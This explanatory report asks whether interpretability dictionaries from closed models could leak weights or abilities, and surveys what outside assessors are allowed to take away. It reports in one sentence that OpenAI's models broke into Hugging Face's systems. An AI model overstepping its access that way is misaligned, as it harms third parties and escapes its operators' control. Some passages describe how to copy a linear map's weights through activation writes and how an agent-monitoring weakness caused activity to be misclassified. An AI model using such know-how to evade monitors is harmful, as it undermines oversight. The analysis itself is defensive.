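Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's closed model GPT-4. The activations came from the residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced these activations, GPT-4's loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) announced the work without releasing the GPT-4 dictionary.

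The 10% figure describes how much the dictionary degraded GPT-4's performance while all of the model's layers were still running. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contained a tenth of GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues chose this comparison because the usual score, the share of the damage from deletion that a dictionary avoids, makes dictionaries look too good. Deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their dictionary scored 98.2%. If a model's loss is 2 nats normally and 10 nats after deletion, that score still means a rise of 0.14 nats, which is substantial for a large language model.

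Even a very large dictionary therefore loses a lot. If GPT-4's residual stream were 8,192 numbers wide, as in the earlier 70-billion-weight example, a dictionary with 16 million latents would have over 260 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents.

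McDougall and colleagues spliced the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries into the Gemma 3 models on about 2 million tokens of text. The loss consistently rose more with SAEs for the residual stream than with those for MLP or attention outputs, although FVU was about the same at all three sites. This is probably because an MLP's output is only one of the terms that the model adds to the residual stream. An SAE that distorts that term leaves what is already in the stream intact, whereas an SAE on the residual stream can distort everything in it. A low splicing loss for an MLP dictionary may therefore reflect how little of the signal passes through that site more than how good the dictionary is.

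McDougall and colleagues also found that adding a skip connection, the direct linear map W_skip, lowered the FVU of both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found the same improvement on the small model Pythia 160M, with no loss of interpretability. A provider that includes the skip connection therefore exports a better substitute for the MLP.

### Transcoders as substitutes for one MLP

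A transcoder has to turn an MLP's input into the MLP's output, so the identity matrix would fail a splicing experiment. When a transcoder does well in one, the transcoder file can do most of what that MLP does, at least on text like the test text.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens. For comparison, they spliced in SAEs trained on the same MLP's output. At the same number of active latents, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The learning rate had been tuned on transcoders, which may have favored them. But the SAEs had the easier task, because they only reconstructed output that the model's own MLP had already computed.

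One case study by Dunefsky and colleagues gives an idea of what such a file contains. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 is important for this. The researchers replaced that MLP with a transcoder and switched off all but a handful of its latents, which were enough to recover most of the preference for later years. Matching this performance took many more of the original neurons. The most important latents respond to years in a certain range and raise the probability of the years that follow.

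So the file contained a small piece of a capability in a form that people could read, but only with the help of other parts of GPT-2. Dunefsky and colleagues used the model's token embeddings to see which years activated each latent, and its output matrix to see which years each latent promoted. Someone with only the transcoder would have a rule relating directions, without knowing which years those directions represented. The capability also depended on an attention head in layer 9, which brought the first year to the position where the model makes its prediction.

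Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders also resemble the original MLPs more closely than their design suggests. They searched 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both matched those of a single neuron, with cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Few latents matched in the early layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share that matched rose from 6% in the 1B model to 37% in the 27B model. The matching latents tend to be active often, so they made up 58% of all latent activity in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. The other latents varied more from one training run to the next.

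Wider transcoders matched more of the neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 latents matched 78% of the MLP's neurons, and one with 256,000 latents matched 93%. The matches are rough copies at a cosine of 0.7, but they are far closer than chance would produce. A provider should therefore assume that a transcoder for a late layer reveals approximate weights as well as behaviour. The share of matches was highest in the largest Gemma model, which suggests that transcoders could reveal more of the weights in frontier models.

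### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with cross-layer transcoders and called the result a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers, and each transcoder reads the residual stream that the replacement model itself has produced so far.

Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Since the original was right on every remaining prompt, the replacement was wrong whenever the two disagreed. Excluding the confident predictions made the test harder by removing the easy tokens.

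Agreeing half the time is far above chance for a choice among thousands of tokens, so the transcoder had learned much of what the MLPs do. But a model that makes mistakes this often on uncertain tokens would be a poor copy of the original. Agreement on single tokens also doesn't show how well the replacement would do on a long task, such as writing a program.

Errors compound in a replacement model because the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but after the first few layers it receives slightly wrong ones that it never saw in training. For the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7%, even with 30 million latents and 235 active per token. The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, and the higher error for Haiku suggests that its replacement would match the original less often.

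*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence that the shortcuts cross-layer transcoders learned in a toy model also occur in real language models. These shortcuts are a serious problem for explaining the original model, but they would hardly matter to someone trying to copy its abilities.

### What the holder of every transcoder still lacks

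A set of transcoders, one for each layer, replaces a model's MLPs, which are its largest part. In the 70-billion-weight example, the MLPs have about 56 billion weights, or 80% of the total. Attention has about 12 billion, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores have about 2 billion.

The missing 14 billion weights are essential. Without attention, information can't move between tokens, so the model would have to predict each token from the previous one alone. Ameisen and colleagues give examples in which the interesting computation happens in attention. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, their transcoder-based analysis could show that it copied the letter of the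 correct option, but not how it chose that option.

The holder would also lack the error terms, which are the differences between the MLPs' true outputs and the transcoders' predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they run the original model on it, calculate these differences and add them back to the predictions. They also keep the original model's attention patterns for that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but an outsider can't do this for a new prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns come from running the original model.

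The errors are larger on some inputs than on others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that requested malware, partly in scrambled letters. Almost everything in their analysis of the scrambled part was error. Transcoders may therefore miss much of what a model does with unusual inputs, possibly including some of the dangerous capabilities that a provider most wants to protect.

A provider could fill some of these gaps by exporting more. The research group OpenMOSS has also built sparse replacements for attention layers. According to Neuronpedia, OpenMOSS combines these with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, and Neuronpedia can now analyse one for Qwen3-1.7B. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the same combination to a chess model. The replacements explained more than 60% of the variance in every module they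 imitated, but less for attention in the middle layers than elsewhere. An outsider with both kinds of file would have an approximation of nearly everything except the token tables and the error terms. A provider would be safer treating a request for both as a request for a rough copy of the model.

Alternatively, a rival could keep the exported transcoders fixed and train new attention layers and token tables around them. Nobody appears to have tried this. The transcoders would be slower and less accurate than the MLPs they replace. In the 70-billion-weight example, a transcoder with 131,072 latents needs about 1.07 billion multiplications per token just to find which latents are active, compared with 0.7 billion for the whole MLP. A rival could get exact MLPs free from an open-weight model, so the plan would make sense only if the closed model's MLPs had learned something that no open model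 had.

An export budget small enough to prevent theft of the model would also prevent export of the full set of transcoders. If each layer had its own secret rotation, a rival who obtained the transcoders would have to work out how to connect them across layers.

### Repairing the damage from splicing

Someone who has the rest of the model can undo much of the harm that a spliced dictionary does. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and adjusted the model around it using low-rank adaptation. This method adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix W, so that the layer computes Wx + ABx. They trained only A and B, aiming to make the spliced model's predictions match the original's.

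Across the Gemma Scope SAEs tested, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss after training on only 15 million tokens. In one experiment, adapting just the layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

The effect was larger when they spliced several SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B together:

| SAEs spliced in | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
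|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs and no adaptation, the model did worse than one that guesses based only on token frequency. After adaptation, it worked reasonably well again. So the five dictionaries had preserved most of the information the model needed, but in a form the later layers couldn't use without adaptation.

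Test scores recovered less than the loss did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma 2 9B scored 70.0% normally, 64.2% with an SAE spliced in and 65.7% after adaptation. The 2B and 27B models regained only about a third of what they had lost, though the 27B model's changes were barely larger than the margin of error.

The method requires the original model, because the adapters modify its weights and the training compares the adapted model's predictions with the original's. Chen and colleagues' results therefore aren't evidence that an outsider could turn a dictionary into a working model. But they show that a high splicing loss can exaggerate how much information a dictionary discards, so a provider shouldn't take a poor splicing score as a sign that a file is safe to release.

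### Could an exported file help train a rival model?

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. In the simplest version, the student learns from text the teacher has written. If the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token are available, the student can also learn from those, which contain more information than the text.

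A dictionary might also let a student train on predicting which latents are active in the teacher, which would give it guidance about intermediate steps as well as final answers. Latents are more convenient targets than raw activations because only a few are active at a time and many stand for recognisable concepts.

The dictionary file doesn't show which latents are active on a given text. To find out, someone has to run the teacher and pass its activations through the encoder. The student's own activations can't replace them, and fitting a map from the student's activations to the teacher's would also require activations from the teacher. The example passages that usually come with a dictionary show some of the active latents, but in the earlier example they totaled only about 21 million tokens, while even small pretraining experiments use billions.

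No published experiment appears to have taken only the exported dictionary file from a stronger model and trained the same student with and without it. Two studies come fairly close.

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on targets from a public SAE for GPT-2 (124 million parameters). For each training token, they ran GPT-2, found the SAE latents that most affected GPT-2's prediction, and trained the student to predict those latents. The student then compressed its predictions into an extra vector, which it used to predict the next token. They compared this method with ordinary training and with distillation from GPT-2's output probabilities, using 20 billion tokens for each. The table shows average perplexity on three text collections. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

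| Student size | Ordinary training | Distillation from outputs | Latents as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 386 million | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 1.38 billion | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

Latents helped, and with a longer training run the largest student matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. But a company trying to catch up with a closed model would be learning from a stronger teacher, and only the smallest student here was smaller than its teacher. For that student, the latents gave almost no advantage over ordinary distillation. The students trained on latent targets also had a different design and used more computation than the ordinarily trained ones, so the dictionary may not account for all the gains.

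This method also needs far more than the dictionary file. Tack and colleagues had GPT-2's activations, and gradients through GPT-2, for all of the training text. The provider of a closed model would have to supply the equivalent as a service. At the earlier estimate of 165 bytes per token, the latent values for 20 billion tokens would total 3.3 TB, nearly 800 times the size of one dictionary. An export budget that counted these values would stop the process long before it reached that total.

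In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used the dictionary without running the source model again. They trained an SAE on the activations of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and inserted it, frozen, into a target model of the same design and size. They trained low-rank adapters on question-and-answer pairs so that the target's predictions were about the same with and without the SAE, then removed the SAE and kept the adapters. For about $1 of computing, the target reached over 97% of the reasoning score of a version trained with reinforcement learning. They report that ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without an SAE, produced no meaningful reasoning.

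The training may have brought out abilities that the target model already had, rather than moving them from another model in the dictionary. The method also worked when the SAE came from the target model itself, and a dictionary can't import an ability that its source doesn't have. The control is hard to interpret too, because removing the SAE also changed the training objective. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters in almost the same way, and after they removed the SAE, scores on MMLU and another general test changed by only about a point in either direction. They did not test mathematical reasoning, though, so the two results don't directly conflict.

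Wang and colleagues' method could matter when a company has fine-tuned its closed model from an open one, because an outsider could insert the exported dictionary into the open model without any activations from the closed one. A dictionary from a closed model with no open relative wouldn't fit any open model. A rival could still learn from the text that the closed model writes for any customer, and an SAE on its own probably adds little to that.

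### Steering directions

A latent's direction can also serve to change what a model does. Chen and colleagues steer a model by replacing the activation x with

x + α(x·v)v

where v is the latent's direction, with length 1, and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies whatever the activation already contains along v, and α = −1 removes it. For x = (2, 0.2) and v = (1, 0), setting α to −1 gives (0, 0.2). The vector w in a linear probe is also a direction, so someone could use it in the same way.

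Steering requires write access to the activations. A customer who sends text to a closed model doesn't have that, so a direction for refusals, for example, wouldn't help them switch refusals off. It could help if the provider let outsiders edit latents, but the provider would then need to limit which edits it accepts. It could also help someone who had stolen the weights or had a closely related open model, but that person could find similar directions without the file, since a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples.

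## Where dictionaries have been trained in practice, and what was released

No developer appears to have exported a full dictionary from a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained large dictionaries on their own closed models and published findings about them, but have not released the dictionaries' parameters. Developers who work on models with public weights routinely release full dictionaries. Two arrangements fall between these practices: a research service that runs outsiders' code beside a hosted model, and a pilot programme that places an interpretability company inside OpenAI.

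| Model and owner | Who did the training | Where | What left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's systems | Paper, code, example passages for latents |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | Paper, example passages for latents |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | Papers, diagrams of how latents interact on chosen prompts |
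| Gemma 2 and 3, Google (public weights) | Google DeepMind | Google's systems | The dictionaries |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Meta (public weights) | Goodfire | Outside Meta | The dictionaries |
| Models hosted by NDIF (public weights) | Outside researchers | NDIF's servers | Values that the researcher marks for return |
| OpenAI's own models | Goodfire, if it trains any dictionaries or probes | OpenAI's systems | Some findings |

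### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

When OpenAI announced its dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 in June 2024, it released a paper, code, a full set of autoencoders for the small open model GPT-2, and a web viewer for latents from both models. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder and gave no reason for withholding it.

The viewer shows passages of text on which a latent is active. One GPT-4 latent is active on phrases about people and things being flawed, and its passages include a religious text about corruption in churches and a remark that every programming system has warts. A visitor can judge whether the description fits these passages, but can't try the latent on a new sentence or measure how close its direction is to another latent's. OpenAI warned that many latents had no clear pattern or were also active on text unrelated to the concept they seemed to represent.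 It also said it had no good way to check interpretations. Outsiders have even less to go on, because they see only the passages that OpenAI chose to display. They can test the method with the code and the GPT-2 autoencoders, but they can't test the findings about GPT-4.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Anthropic published the paper and an online browser with example passages, but not the SAEs.

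For a day in May 2024, Anthropic also let anyone talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which it had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the model kept bringing up the bridge. Only text left Anthropic's systems. This was a very limited form of the hosted access described earlier, since users could choose neither the latent nor the strength of the change. But it shows that a provider can let outsiders see what a latent does without giving them its direction or the rest of the dictionary.

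Anthropic published interactive diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku that show which latents influenced which others on particular prompts. They come from the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained. A diagram shows more about the model's computation than a list of passages does, but only for the prompt that Anthropic picked. In 2025, Anthropic helped release software for making such diagrams, along with transcoders for small open-weight models but not the Haiku transcoder. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it withheld the dictionaries for both Claude models.

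### Full release for models with public weights

Google DeepMind has published its dictionaries for the Gemma models, including Gemma Scope 2, which has over a trillion parameters. Goodfire released one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of two Meta models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, January 2025). It shared them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and didn't need Meta to take part.

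Goodfire also used these SAEs in Ember, a commercial interface that let customers inspect and change a model's latents. So when the underlying model was public, Goodfire was willing to give away dictionaries that it also earned money from.

According to the release, an average of 121 latents are active per token in the 70B dictionary and 91 in the 8B one. These figures help to estimate how much data a hosted service would send out. If a service sent 2 bytes for each active latent's value and 2 bytes for its index, the 70B dictionary would produce 484 bytes per token, almost three times the 165 bytes in the earlier example with 40 active latents. An export allowance of 4.3 GB would then cover about 9 million tokens instead of 26 million, so a provider should base its allowance on the dictionary's measured sparsity.

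The training text posed little difficulty either. Goodfire trained its earlier SAE for Llama 3 8B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, so publishing passages from it would reveal nothing new.

According to Goodfire's *our approach to safety*, the company removed latents associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour from Ember, its programming interface, but safety researchers could apply for access to them. Developers rarely state why they restrict part of a dictionary, but Goodfire gave misuse as its reason. Ember's customers could edit latents in a running model, so a latent for malicious behaviour might have helped them make the model behave maliciously.

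For an open model, such a filter can only slow someone down, because they can download the weights and train another dictionary. It would work better for a closed model with a hosted editing service, because users would have no other way to reach the activations. But safety assessors are most likely to want the same latents that a provider would remove, so a provider that copied Goodfire's filter would also need to copy its application procedure.

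### Running outsiders' code beside a hosted model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest public equivalent to running an outsider's training code inside a provider's systems. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared processors, and researchers send it experiments written with the NNsight library.

An experiment looks like ordinary code for PyTorch, a standard neural network library, but the researcher's computer doesn't execute it. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF as JSON, a plain-text format. NDIF's servers insert these operations between the model's own steps, run everything together, and return the values that the researcher marked with the save command. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, has to send the model's internal vectors to any user who wants to work on them. NDIF instead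 runs the user's operations on the servers that hold the vectors, as in-boundary training does.

Training can run remotely too. *NNsight and NDIF* lists training loops, weight updates and gradients among what users can write, and a single setting sends an experiment to the servers. A researcher could therefore train a probe on NDIF and retrieve only the probe. The service would probably suit a large dictionary less well, since training one would mean running billions of tokens through a model that many users share.

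Researchers can save any intermediate value in an experiment, including raw activations. This is harmless when the weights are public, but a closed provider would have to allow only approved outputs, such as a dictionary's matrices. The graph format would help because a reviewer would read a list of known operations (PyTorch has 217 basic ones) instead of an arbitrary program. NNsight can also check the size and type of every value on the researcher's computer before anything runs, which should reduce failed submissions.

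A closed provider would also have to restrict what users can write into the model, because someone who can set a linear map's input and read its output can copy its weights. Suppose the map multiplies its input by a matrix with columns (2, 0.5) and (−1, 3). An input of (1, 0) gives the first column, (2, 0.5), and an input of (0, 1) gives the second.

The same method works at full scale. One demonstration in *NNsight and NDIF* sets three of the 14,336 inputs of a linear map in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model end a sentence with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". With a prompt of 14,336 tokens, a user could set a different input to 1 at each token and all the others to 0. The outputs would then be the map's entire matrix of 59 million weights. Ordinary dictionary training only reads activations, so a provider could disable writing to them. For training that relies on splicing,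 the provider could supply its own routine and keep outsiders from setting values directly.

A service like this wouldn't be enough to get large models studied, because researchers often choose small ones even when larger ones are available. The NDIF team surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models existed by then. The team suggests that engineering difficulties are partly why. A closed provider that offered in-boundary training might also have to offer technical help.

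### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test AI systems for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Goodfire's task is the closest to dictionary training. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They mainly aim to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes on.

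Goodfire, an outside company, will use its own software to study a closed model's internals inside the provider boundary, so OpenAI has accepted some of the risk of outside code near its weights. However, the description of Goodfire's role doesn't mention dictionaries or probes. It also leaves open who would own such files and whether Goodfire could take them away.

Goodfire has the experience to train both dictionaries and probes. It built the system that collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking for an SAE, and in September 2026 it published its probes for reward hacking. Probes seem the better fit for monitoring a training run, which requires checking repeatedly for the same few faults with little compute. A dictionary could be more useful for debugging unexplained behaviour.

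Either kind of file could stay at OpenAI and be just as useful to its main users, who already work there. Embedding therefore removes much of the practical need for export. The drawback is that everyone else will see Goodfire's conclusions but may not have a file to check them against.

### What other assessors may take away

Transluce has described its own terms in more detail, and they suggest how OpenAI might treat a dictionary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may ask them to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from their report, and they may not publish any results about internal-only models.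 The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under those terms, an assessor couldn't publish a dictionary for an internal-only model. For a released model, OpenAI could probably object to its release on intellectual property grounds. Goodfire's terms may differ, but they are probably not much looser for files than Transluce's are for text.

Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from published findings, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If the same terms applied to interpretability work, Apollo might report that a model has a latent for deceiving its users but have to leave out the latent's direction and the passages that activate it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right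 to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. With that explanation, readers would at least know that something was missing.

Timing is another constraint. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a dictionary fits only one version of a model, so a long delay could leave outsiders with a dictionary for a model that has already been replaced.

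Anthropic chose broader terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It announced employee-like access for six METR staff and gave up any veto over their reports, but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Even under these terms, a provider could presumably redact a table of parameters.

### The case for embedding researchers

The policy research group GovAI made the most detailed case for such arrangements two months before OpenAI's announcement. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider can safely grant deeper access on its own premises than over the internet. A remote researcher needs login credentials, and stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into organisations. The danger is greater when access includes activations or fine-tuning, because an intruder might be able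 to steal weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. On site, the provider can issue its own computers, escort visitors and limit what they carry out.

This argument applies particularly well to dictionary research because a researcher at the provider has direct access to the model and can retrain a dictionary the same day.

Early pilots give some support to the argument, although they examined monitoring and agent behaviour rather than dictionaries. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused agent activity to be misclassified, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

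In the second pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved. An interpretability researcher working on site with that restriction would be no better off than one with an exported file.

Embedding has its own risks for the provider, because visitors may overhear conversations or see systems outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues propose restricted permissions, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They note that the United States bars some senior bank examiners for a year from paid work for banks they supervised. They argue that with strong enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to go straight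 to a rival.

Rules like these control people, and most of them don't protect a file once it has left the provider. Charnock and colleagues therefore also suggest screening material before it leaves, as secure environments for health data do. They cite another precedent that could work without any export. In American patent cases, experts for one side can inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer, but they may not remove copies, and every inspection is logged. A provider could keep its dictionaries in a similar reading room, where other researchers could check a published result against the dictionary file and the running model.

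### Objections to OpenAI's programme

Critics object mainly that OpenAI offered much less than it had promised. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope, noting that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

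Contact with the model developer's staff could affect which dictionary researchers train. Employees know which layers behaved strangely, which training runs went wrong and what text a model has already seen. An outsider without that knowledge may study the wrong site in the model or the wrong corpus.

Apollo has since made a similar complaint about scope. Its head of research said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's ...", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from firmly concluding whether models would act against users. A dictionary trained under a comparable limit would describe the model at one stage and would not cover behaviour that appeared later.

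OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who have not been approved in advance, and they can use a process to get formal statements about things they learn informally. The company also says it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since access to one model and a few staff could well be enough to train useful dictionaries in a first project but is less than an employee could see.

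Another objection is that Goodfire may not be independent enough of OpenAI. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and one of three safety employees the company dismissed in October. He argues that embedded auditing will only work if auditors have real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Goodfire's role looks more like a specific job. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

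Goodfire's business ties make its position more complicated than those of the other three. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and usage credits. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it would benefit commercially from a successful project at OpenAI. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks also covered a possible partnership. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down the purchase because it believed it could be more valuable on its own.

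A company in that position might be reluctant to publish something that embarrassed a large customer and possible future buyer. Declining the offer is some evidence that it values its independence. But Goodfire also has financial backing from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to watch what Goodfire takes away, regardless of what a dictionary would reveal technically. OpenAI's rules for the programme include waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which could reduce both problems.

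These concerns matter less when Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers find faults in training, since the researchers can test its advice themselves. If OpenAI later cites Goodfire's findings as outside evidence that a model is safe, the concerns matter more, and a second group with no commercial stake should be able to examine the same dictionaries, even if only on OpenAI's premises.

### What these cases can't settle

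OpenAI and Anthropic gave no reason for keeping their dictionaries private, and the decision alone isn't good evidence for any particular explanation. They may have thought that releasing the dictionaries would be dangerous. They may also have seen little point in releasing them, since GPT-4's dictionary would have taken up about 520 GB at the width assumed earlier, and outsiders couldn't have run it on new text. OpenAI may also have preferred to keep GPT-4's true width secret.

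The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence in the other direction, because there have been almost no real-world tests. Dictionaries for Gemma and Llama are freely available, but nobody needs to reconstruct weights that they can download. Owners have not released the dictionaries that might be useful to an attacker.

Even if providers began exporting dictionaries tomorrow, a good record would take time to build. Suppose they exported 30 and none led to a leak. If the risk were the same each time, it could still be as high as about 10% per export, at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. This also assumes that someone would notice a leak, and a competitor who learned something useful from a dictionary would have good reason not to disclose it.

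Goodfire's project may not add much to this record. If it ends with published findings but no exported files, that could be because OpenAI's own researchers were the main users and never needed to export the files.

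## Evidence from health-data environments that release trained models

Researchers who can't take patient records away can study them in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computer system whose staff check every result before it leaves. Increasingly, the result researchers want to take out is a trained model, so TRE staff have had to decide when a file of learned numbers is safe to release. This is the closest existing practice to exporting a dictionary. The question is becoming more pressing in Europe. Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* explains that new rules there require all secondary use of health data, such as research, to take place in secure environments, and that these environments still have few tools for releasing AI models.

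### Why a model is harder to check than a table

A trusted research environment (TRE) removes names from the records, blocks internet access and prevents copying. Staff then review whatever the researcher wants to publish. For a table, they mainly look for cells that describe very few people. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table showing that one female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. People who knew her could recognise her and learn how she died. Staff usually refuse any cell with fewer than a set number of people.

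Staff worry much less about regressions, because every record influences every coefficient and no coefficient belongs to one person. A trained model, however, can have millions of parameters in a binary file that nobody can read, and with that many parameters it may memorise unusual records. Support vector machines store some of their training records outright, and nearest-neighbour models store all of them.

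Most TREs let researchers see the records, whereas in-boundary training is meant to keep activations from outsiders. Ritchie and colleagues mention a closer match, the remote job server, where users submit code and receive only results. Unlike ordinary TRE users, these users can't see the data directly, which gives them a reason to hide records in their output. Ritchie and colleagues think this would be easy to spot in the code for a regression but harder in the code for a machine-learning model.

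### What GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML tested

GRAIMATTER was an eight-month British project to work out how trusted research environments (TREs) should check trained models. The team published its findings in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). In earlier interviews with 20 TREs, researchers had found no mature process for such checks.

The team trained several common types of model on tables of health records, including decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines. They then simulated attacks on the models, running 1,066,950 experiments in total. Most of the attacks used membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Knowing that it was can be sensitive in itself, for example if every record came from a cancer patient.

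These attacks work because models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. An attacker with similar data can train a stand-in model, learn how its outputs differ between records that were and weren't in its training data, and look for the same difference in the real model. The team also tested a worst-case attack, in which the attacker received the real model's outputs for half of the true training and test records, each correctly labelled as training or test, and had to classify the other half. A real attacker who already had this information would have little reason to attack, but the test shows whether the model's outputs reveal which records it was trained on. It often revealed risks that the stand-in attacks missed, while the reverse was rare.

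The same settings could be safe on one dataset and dangerous on another. For some random forests, the attack's AUC was 0.5 (no better than guessing) on one dataset and 1.0 (perfect) on another. The team concluded that staff have to test each model before release.

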